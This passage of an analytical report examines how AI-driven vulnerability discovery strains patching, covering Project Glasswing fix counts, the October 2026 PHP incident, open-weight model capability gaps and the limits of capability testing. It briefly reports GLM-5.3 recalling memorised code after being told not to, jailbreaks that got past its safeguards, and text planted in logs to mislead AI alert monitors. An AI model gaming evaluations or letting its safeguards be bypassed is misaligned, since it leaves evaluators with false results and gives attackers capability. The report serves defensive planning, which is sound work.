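Somebody has to confirm each flaw and report it, then write, test and release a fix, then install it on every affected machine. The table gives recent figures for these steps from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which tracks its reports; Mosk; *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026); and *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), which cites data from the telecoms company Verizon.

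| Step | Who does it | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | The finder or a security firm | Firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 suspected flaws by 2 November 2026 |
| Report it | The finder or a go-between | Usually 90 days until the finder publishes the details |
| Write and test a fix | The software's maker, or volunteers | Median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports to Google's Chrome in 2026 |
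| Release it | The maker, then distributors that repackage the software | Median of one day for Linux distributions to pass on a fix |
| Install it | Whoever runs the machine | Median of 43 days in 2025 for flaws that attackers were already using |

Confirming a flaw takes skilled people. A security firm reproduces it, judges its severity and writes a report, and Anthropic describes this review as the step that limits its pace. Delay wastes some of this work. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that had already been patched when Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities.

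The time to fix a flaw varies widely. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, gives them 120 days to fix a flaw. Lbath and colleagues checked 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to a released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest six weeks was 148 days, but that period included only 28 fixes.

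A fix also has to remove the whole mistake without breaking anything else. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes left part of the flaw in place. For example, Larkfile's engineer might add the missing permission check to folder downloads but overlook folder sharing by link, which lacks the same check. That part of the flaw would remain even though every test of folder downloads would pass.

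AI systems can now write many fixes, though people still need to review them. *After Cheap Discovery* reports that such systems produce plausible patches for more than 80% of flaws in benchmarks of C and C++ programs. "Plausible" means only that the patch blocks the original demonstration of the flaw and passes the existing tests. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one programme that combines AI with human review.

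Organisations have become slower to install fixes, at least for flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix them rose from 32 days to 43. Between 60% and 70% were still open after a week, even in organisations with mature security teams.

Most published data on how long flaws take to fix covers the software makers that keep the best records. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found patch dates for 590 exploited flaws, and 532 of those dates came from Red Hat or Microsoft.

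### Counting the Glasswing fixes

Critics have concluded that Project Glasswing finds many flaws and fixes few, based on a May count and a November count that measure different things. Anthropic's November total is higher than the critics' figure.

| Count | Fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May: serious flaws reported to open-source projects | 75 | 530 | 14% |
| Anthropic, 2 November: reported flaws of any severity | 629 | 5,087 | 12% |
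| Garrity, November: valid entries in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 | 5,276 | 4% |

The May count leaves out the flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products, along with 827 confirmed serious flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. Anthropic said the count was low because most projects were still within their 90 days, some had probably made fixes without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

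Anthropic's November count includes 3,225 reports that it sent to maintainers without having a security firm check them. Garrity's count uses Anthropic's ledger of findings, which are at first listed only as coded entries. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger had 7,349 entries. Garrity removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn, and found that 217 of the rest were marked as fixed.

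The gap between 629 and 217 probably comes mostly from timing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger identifies a flaw only when its disclosure period ends, so a recently patched flaw may not yet appear there as fixed. Between Garrity's September and November counts, fixed entries in the ledger rose only from 202 to 217, while the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629. Garrity suspects careless record-keeping. In either case, outsiders can check only the 217, and the true total is probably higher.

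Garrity also doubts Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, because the ledger has so many duplicates. His point about duplicates and Anthropic's figure can both be right, because Anthropic counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. The 94.2% therefore overstates how many findings were new and worth fixing. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November. In notes on the dashboard, Anthropic wrote that it lowered several totals that month after finding many duplicates among flaws it had already reported.

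### Why large companies have kept up

These low counts don't contradict Mosk's finding that the Glasswing firms fixed outsiders' reports no more slowly than before. Mosk studied large companies whose own engineers fix their products, while Anthropic's counts cover open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

Mosk's data also include only flaws that a company had fixed and disclosed, so they could miss a growing backlog. The estimates imply that the 13 firms in the study disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while all the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month.

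Other programmes show a similar difference between people who fix their own code and people who receive reports from outside. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool, using a weaker model than Mythos Preview, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes by how reports reach the code's owner.

| How reports reach the owner | Programme | Share fixed |
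|---|---|---|
| Automatically, as part of the owner's routine | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 71% |
| As selected reports | Google's Big Sleep | 94% |
| In bulk, after a firm's review | Anthropic | 25% |
| In bulk, without a firm's review | Anthropic | 5% |
| In bulk, from a fuzzer | syzbot, for the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 26% |

The comparison is rough because the programmes' reports differ in severity, reliability and age. Anthropic's unreviewed reports roughly tripled between May and November, so many projects have had little time to respond. But syzbot's bulk reports were already going unfixed between 2019 and 2023, before AI models were finding many flaws.

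When flaws are reported faster than people can fix them, the backlog keeps growing. A project that can fix eight flaws a month and receives reports of ten has 24 waiting after a year. If better scanners double the reports to 20 a month, it has 144 waiting after a year. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this as a queue and adds that overload also makes people worse at choosing which flaws to fix first.

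### What a published fix reveals

Because attackers can find a flaw by comparing the fixed program with the old one, software makers try to give everyone the fix at once. In October 2026 this went wrong for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known.

PHP had two flaws in how it cleaned up memory when a request used too much. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) warns that the flaws could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that researchers at the security company Calif found them using an AI model, although a person decided where to look.

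According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* (2026), the underlying memory problem had been known since 2024, but work on a fix repeatedly stalled. The foundation that supports PHP has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

The timeline below draws on Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) for the first reports and the attempt on 17 October. Its times are in UTC and come from the foundation's account, as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

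| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August | PHP receives the first report. A second team finds the flaws independently later that month. |
| 17 October | Sensors that watch for attacks record an attempt. |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE identifiers spread online, without technical details. |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP warns users and moves the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. |
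| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack. |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes programs that contain the fix. |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone. |

Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the fix early so that it could prepare its packages. It published them too soon, which gave attackers more than six hours to study the changes while most defenders had no fix to install. The packages contained compiled programs rather than source code, but attackers can find changes by comparing compiled programs too.

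Attack attempts began within hours of PHP's release. The early fix was only one cause, since the video also helped attackers and the attempt on 17 October came before any of the leaks. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* later reported the first confirmed successful attack, against a researcher's decoy server.

Many organisations took their websites offline, including London's Metropolitan Police and the Australian agency that publishes security advice. By mid-November attackers had made millions of attempts, but ITPro reports only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the attack was harder to carry out on a real site than in a demonstration. More break-ins may still come to light.

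AI could shorten the time between a fix and the first attack. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser components within hours. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from public information alone.

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws doesn't yet show attackers getting faster. Among flaws added within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. But about a quarter were listed by the day they were published, so even a fix applied that day would have come too late for some victims.

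### The race between patching and exploitation

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a paper published by Georgetown University's CSET, models what happens after a flaw becomes public. Defenders have to write a patch and get it onto computers, while attackers have to write an exploit and spread it. The paper uses past delays in these steps to estimate how many computers are exposed at any time.

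About 80% of flaws already have a patch on the day they become public, and makers can usually patch the rest faster than attackers can write exploits, so writing patches faster would help little. Installing them five times faster would reduce the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25%, and CSET expects a much larger benefit by day 100. CSET calls this a 400% decrease in exposed computers, which is impossible, but it may mean that slow installation leaves five times as many exposed.

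A simplified calculation shows why the benefit grows. Suppose 5% of computers never get the patch, and half of the other unpatched ones get it every h days:

share still exposed after t days = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^(t/h)

| Days after the patch | Slow installation (h = 50) | Five times faster (h = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 94% |
| 5 | 94% | 72% |
| 30 | 68% | 17% |
| 100 | 29% | 5% |

Installing the patch faster leaves attackers about a quarter fewer targets if they have an exploit by day 5, but only about 5% fewer if AI gives them one by day 1. With faster installation, nearly all the computers still exposed on day 100 are those that never get the patch.

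Automatic updates speed up installation, but it can still take weeks. In research that Lbath and colleagues cite, covering 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent updates took 27 days to reach half the machines, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Automatic updates can also cause failures. In another study, after 3% of automated security updates to the components a program relies on, the program could no longer be built.

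### Late and missing patches

Schneier points out that much old software, especially in connected devices, has no security team to update it. Large organisations also have a good reason to delay installing updates. An update can break a system they depend on, so they test it first.

A lot of old software can remain in use. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions the project no longer supported. Moving to a newer version can break a website's design or add-ons. PHP is also built into firewalls, phone systems and other products whose owners may not know it is there.

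Old software versions can still be safe if somebody adapts the fix for them. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the company protected more than six million websites by updating all 15 PHP versions it offered. Its engineers wrote their own fixes for the eight versions that had no official one. A small business running its own server could hardly do the same.

These adapted fixes also make network scans less reliable. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports that Shodan found about 884,000 machines running PHP 8.1 or older. Some of them may have received a fix without a change in their version number, and hundreds of thousands of other machines didn't show a version. A security executive told ITPro that external scans had given teams both false alarms and false reassurance.

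Some organisations patch late because they don't expect an attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls these "trailing-edge organizations" and cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. A company too small to be worth a skilled attacker's time can reasonably spend little on security, but Murphy and Stone argue that AI will change this by making each attack cheaper.

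When nobody can patch a machine in time, its owner can disconnect it from the internet. The EU's emergency response team advised this for PHP servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Disconnecting the machine stops attacks from the internet, but it also stops the service the machine provides, which a hospital or a shop may not be able to do without for long.

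### Memory-safe languages

Some defences work without anyone knowing where the flaws are. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed measures and found it strong for only one, writing software in memory-safe languages.

In C, programmers have to make sure that every instruction stays within the right part of memory. A memory-safe language such as Rust checks this automatically. It normally rejects code with a mistake before the program runs, or stops the running program before an attacker can corrupt its memory.

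Google has increasingly used memory-safe languages for new code in Android. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. That share could also have fallen because other flaws became more common, so these figures alone don't show how many memory errors disappeared. If the number of other flaws had stayed the same, the number of memory errors would have fallen by about 92%.

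The benefit of memory-safe languages comes mainly from new code, and rewriting old code is expensive. AI models have translated C programs into safe Rust, but none longer than a few thousand lines. Memory safety also would not have prevented Larkfile's missing permission check or most of the vulnerabilities that curl's maintainers confirmed in 2026. Formal proof can rule out more kinds of mistake, but only those its specification covers.

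### Isolation and unused services

Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a flaw. Chrome's Site Isolation runs each website in a separate process, so a malicious page that exploits a browser flaw can't easily read data from a bank's page in another tab. Lbath and colleagues report that Site Isolation covers 94 bugs from 2014 to 2018 that let one site bypass the barriers protecting another. New reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months, although these are small numbers.

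Companies can divide their networks in the same way. If Larkfile's warehouse server holds only delivery records and can't connect to the payroll system, a thief who exploits the missing check gets only those records. In Faghani's simulations, dividing a network could limit the spread of an attack more than faster patching alone, especially when most machines connected through a few central ones. Doing both worked best. These results come from a model. Lbath and colleagues found no measured outcome for the related advice to give every user and program as few permissions as possible.

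Adding isolation to existing software takes a lot of work because engineers have to decide what each component needs to access. The barrier can also have flaws, as the escapes from Firefox's sandbox showed.

Removing unused features leaves less code that an attacker can reach. In research cited by Lbath and colleagues, tailoring the Linux kernel to a particular use removed 50% to 85% of this reachable code. One company used AI to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger could reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program. These figures measure the amount of code removed, not the number of flaws, so an 85% cut doesn't mean 85% fewer successful attacks.

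Often an owner only needs to change a setting. The confirmed PHP break-ins mainly affected Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Blocking internet access to those pages would have closed that route, even if the owner had never heard of the flaw. The main difficulty is knowing what is safe to remove, since a feature that looks unused may be essential once a year.

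### Monitoring

Monitoring can detect an attack through an unknown flaw because intruders still have to do something unusual, such as run a new program or copy a large amount of data. According to *php2shell PHP Flaw* (2026), by the web host hosting.com, the sensors that recorded the PHP attack attempt on 17 October were Amazon's decoy servers. The attempt came four days before a fix was available. OVHcloud also used its firewall to monitor for attacks before it had a fix to install.

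Monitoring produces false alarms and misses some attacks. One company reported that 80% of its AI system's alarms were correct over 120 days of real use, but that figure doesn't account for attacks that raised no alarm. In a separate test cited by Lbath and colleagues, an AI system that sorted alarms dismissed at least 40% of the real attacks in one scenario. Attackers may also be able to mislead such systems by planting text in the logs that the AI reads.

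Investigators also need old logs. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advised PHP users to keep logs dating back to 1 August, when the first report reached PHP. By the time the fix came out on 21 September, a company that deletes logs after 30 days would have had none from before 22 August. It could have patched every server that day and still not known whether someone had broken in during the first three weeks of August.

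## When it is safe to assume that defenders will catch a dangerous capability first

A planner who expects stronger AI might assume that defenders will already have fixed the flaws that a dangerous AI system, or a person using one, would exploit. The planner might also assume that defenders will notice the dangerous ability by testing each model before anyone can misuse it. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. For example, testers might recognise a model's hacking ability at once while most servers remain unpatched, or a well-protected server might withstand a model that nobody tested.

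### Assuming that the flaws are already gone

Defenders will have removed the flaws in time only if all of the following are true:

1. Defenders get a strong search tool before attackers do.
2. They use it on the software that attackers will target.
3. They find the flaws that attackers would find.
4. They install the fixes before attackers get a similar tool.
5. Attackers have no easier way in than a flaw that a fix would remove.

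There is good evidence that some large companies have had early access. Far less software has been searched thoroughly, because Glasswing's partners mostly examine their own systems. Nobody has yet shown that defenders find the flaws attackers would have used, since Mosk found no clear fall in the number of zero-days. Whether the fixes arrive in time depends on how long defenders have a search capability that attackers lack.

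### How defenders get early access

Controlled access has become a lasting policy at OpenAI and Anthropic since Project Glasswing began. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

The Chinese company Z.ai chose a short delay instead. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held the parameters back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Vetted security partners evaluated it in the meantime. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but Chrome's developers typically take more than twice that long to fix one reported flaw.

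### How long the head start lasts

Defenders lose their head start when a developer releases an equally capable open-weight model. The developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The institute gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and calculated the time between an open-weight model's release and that of an earlier closed model with a similar score. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks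 in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a later NIST estimate for GLM-5.3.

| Open-weight model | Basis of the comparison | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Several, January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | NIST's estimate | about 4 months |

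AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. So the true gaps may be a little shorter.

A gap of a few months matters more when models improve quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of security tasks models can complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. At that rate, a gap of four to seven months means the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

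Mythos Preview seemed likely to give defenders a longer lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about 15 security benchmarks and placed the model around seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview after 11 to 14 months, but GLM-5.3 came close in under five months. According to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos.

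Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and other tests show a wider gap. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning known flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5, a later model, scored 78%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But Anthropic accepts that the head start from Mythos Preview is over. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

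### Whether five months is enough

Project Glasswing began on 7 April. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it released GLM-5.3's parameters on 28 August, which gave the first partners 143 days. The table compares a quick repair with a slow one, using the repair times from the previous section and assuming defenders need 30 days to search the code and confirm the flaws.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
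|---|---|---|
| Search and confirm | 30 days | 30 days |
| Write and release a fix | 36 days | 119 days |
| Install it on half the machines | 27 days | 43 days |
| Total | 93 days | 192 days |

In the quick case, defenders reach the halfway point on day 93, with 50 days to spare, but half the machines are still vulnerable then. In the slow case, they reach it 49 days too late. The organisations that joined in June had at most 88 days, so they would have run out of time even in the quick case.

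Fewer flaws were fixed than this calculation suggests. By November, open-source projects had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The head start therefore helped companies that could quickly search, fix and update their own products much more than it helped everyone else.

### Attackers who didn't have to wait

The measured gap applies to attackers who wait for an open-weight model as good as the best closed one, but some attackers don't need to wait. On 11 May, five weeks after Glasswing began, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. It bypassed the second login step, such as a code from a phone, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, though the attackers still needed a valid password. The programmer had trusted something that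 the program should have checked, a logic error that a fuzzer would have had trouble recognising.

Criminal groups had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack. Defenders were first in this case, but they found the flaw by studying the criminals' exploits, not by searching the code beforehand.

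Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published evidence is the style of the exploit script, which contained textbook explanations and an invented severity score. That is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

Weaker models can also find flaws in code that experts have searched. In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Provos (2026) describes using three models to find the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw again, including GLM 5.1, an open-weight model older than GLM-5.2. Provos wrote the faulty code in 1998. The flaw was already public, which made it easier to know where to look and what would count as success. A single audit with this method costs tens to a few hundred dollars.

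Finding flaws in software that few people have searched takes even less expertise. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a flaw in six hours, in an add-on installed on more than 40,000 websites. One of the models suggested which type of software to examine. Attackers could probably always find flaws like this one, so early access to stronger models doesn't give defenders a head start in finding them.

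### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks by people using AI agents rose so sharply in October that specialists called the month "Black October". LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) summarises a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most of the firms saw 30% to 100% more attacks than a year earlier or in other months of 2026. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as in the first half of the year, because its staff had no time to help.

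The increase in serious damage is less clear. Rapid7 recorded 41% more attacks but no more critical incidents, and Sophos and Huntress saw about as many cases as the year before. The firms have different customers and count different things, so their figures are hard to combine.

Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes attacks by one person or a small team on at least 19 organisations in August and September. The attackers used Cairn, a free program that gives an AI model a goal, carries out the action the model chooses, reports the result back to the model, and repeats. They often typed little more than a website's name and a one-line goal. They broke into or took data from ten of the organisations, including a US teachers' union with more than a million member records.

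The models were GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, all of which were open-weight and trailed the best closed models, and none refused the work. The attackers mainly used weak passwords, faulty login and permission checks, exposed cloud services and old, publicly known flaws. Palo Alto Networks' researchers concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion in November. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC found that none of the vulnerabilities was new and that attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers combined attack software with cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. According to CyberScoop's report on the same statement,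 the NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the NCSC found that attackers were mostly using weaknesses that organisations had built up over years of neglect, such as easily guessed passwords, rather than known but unpatched flaws. Fixing every software flaw would not have stopped an attacker with a working password, so the premise that attackers have no easier way in was false for many of these victims.

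A flaw may also be called "not new" only because its type is familiar. The teachers' union had a fault in how its site created accounts. If nobody there knew about it, it was a zero-day in the wider sense, and no public catalogue would have listed it. AI makes it easy to look for such faults in software that only one organisation uses, which outside defenders seldom check.

The NCSC's finding covers only attacks it learned of. An attacker with a valuable zero-day has good reason to use it quietly, so such attacks are probably under-represented. The PHP flaws of October were also new, and researchers found them with AI. The finding is good evidence about most attacks this autumn, but not about the most skilled attackers or next year.

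### Assuming that tests will give a warning

The other assumption, that defenders will notice a dangerous ability by testing models, also needs several things to be true:

1. Somebody tests every dangerous model before attackers can use it.
2. The tests include the dangerous ability, with tasks hard enough to measure it.
3. The testers get as much out of the model as attackers later will.
4. Somebody acts on the result in time.

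Outsiders do not reliably test models before release, though some testing does happen. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and US evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, came out on 23 July, four days before the deadline for releasing the model's parameters. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, about three weeks after that model became publicly available to download.

GLM-5.3 also shows that noticing a dangerous capability may not be enough to contain it. Z.ai recognised the danger and announced it, then released the model two weeks later. The warning gave defenders a little time to prepare, but it didn't keep the capability from attackers.

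### Why failure in a test proves little

Someone testing a model for a dangerous capability has to choose the tasks, instructions, tools, budget and number of attempts. There are far too many combinations to try them all, just as a fuzzer can't try every input. One success shows that the model has the capability, provided it didn't cheat, but failure shows only that the model rarely or never succeeds under the chosen conditions.

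Statistics can put a limit on "rarely". If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, testers would have missed the ability 90% of the time with a single attempt and about 35% of the time with ten.

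Attackers can make many more attempts than testers. Suppose a model can break into one company in a hundred. Ten trials would probably all fail, but an attacker who tried a thousand companies would get into about ten. The simulated network in the test had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack, so real success rates may be much lower than those in the test. An attacker can make up for some of the difference by trying more targets.

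More attempts don't help if the tasks are too easy. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it found that no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure what the model could do. Researchers then built harder ones, including ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In UK AISI / CAISI's results, the most capable models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Anthropic already knew that Mythos Preview was dangerous because its staff had asked the model to find and exploit real zero-days. Someone who relied on the older public tests would have underestimated the model.

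The tools a model is given matter as much as the tasks. GPT-6 Sol, for example, did far worse in Kim and colleagues' Windows test without a disassembler. Provos used a program that makes models work through fixed stages, from analysing the code to building a test and checking the result, and keeps a written record between stages. A model can't end the search early by declaring that the code looks fine. Attackers can therefore get better results from a model after its release without changing it. Provos goes too far, though, in concluding that finding flaws depends on organising the work rather than on having the best model, since models differ greatly on the same exploit tests.

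Even when a model succeeds on a test, evaluators need to check how it did so. The Straits Times reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. Evaluators who looked only at the final answers would have credited the model with solving problems when it had recalled the solutions.

### The case for defenders

Defenders have advantages, and several analysts expect them to gain in the long run. The maker of a program has its source code and can search it before release, when no attacker has a copy. Once the maker fixes a flaw, every new copy is free of it. Schneier expects these advantages to favour defenders in new software, because AI tools would remove the obvious flaws during development and the remaining ones would be harder for attackers to find. Defenders could also share their discoveries, so that each organisation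 wouldn't have to do its own search.

Schneier adds that AI may write many programs that each serve a single user or organisation, who might delete them soon afterwards. Attackers would usually have no copy to study, and any flaw would put only a few people at risk. This advantage disappears if people upload the programs to shared libraries. The Cairn campaign also suggests that attackers can find some flaws in unique websites without a copy of the code.

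Defenders are already using AI on a large scale. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that Microsoft's October update fixed more than 1,400 flaws, a record for the company, and that Claude apparently helped find many of them. Open-weight models help defenders too, especially those without early access to closed ones. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of businesses and government agencies. Experts in that article expect more attacks soon but think defences will catch up over time.

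This agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which more searching first helps attackers and later helps defenders. But each of the defenders' advantages has a limit. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as its authors can. They can also use one flaw against thousands of victims, which can justify a long search for it. And although a programmer has to fix a flaw only once, somebody has to install the fix on every machine.

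### What a planner may assume

For the next year or two, a planner should assume that attackers will have an unguarded model comparable to today's best about four months after its release, possibly sooner. Provos advises defenders to assume that attackers already have equal ability, which is the safer assumption for flaws that weaker models can find. An organisation should also expect attackers to know of some flaws in its systems that it hasn't fixed.

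Planners can rely on defenders to find flaws first only when the software's maker had early access to the model, scans new code before release and can update nearly every copy within weeks. A browser might qualify. Even then, planners can reasonably assume only that defenders have fixed most, but not all, of the flaws a similar model would find.

If a closed model shows a new ability in a test, defenders can expect an open-weight equivalent within months and schedule their repairs accordingly. If a model fails the test, they shouldn't postpone repairs on that basis. They should record the tools, budget and number of attempts, and repeat the test when better tools appear.

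The autumn attacks do support the assumption that ordinary precautions still stop most attackers. Provos recommends three that work even when nobody knows about the flaw: requiring physical security keys to log in, blocking servers from contacting unapproved outside addresses, and letting computers run only approved programs. By Provos's own analysis of public reports, these would have hindered about 65% of the break-ins examined, though an attacker might still have found another way in.

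In the long run, a planner may expect new and well-maintained software to become much harder to attack, if defenders keep finding flaws faster than programmers add them. Old software needs separate protection, such as isolation. By 2029, Larkfile's newest version might withstand attacks by every available model, while the server in the warehouse still runs version 4.3. Schneier also expects attackers to target people and use stolen passwords more as software improves, so a planner can't assume that break-ins will fall as much as software flaws do.
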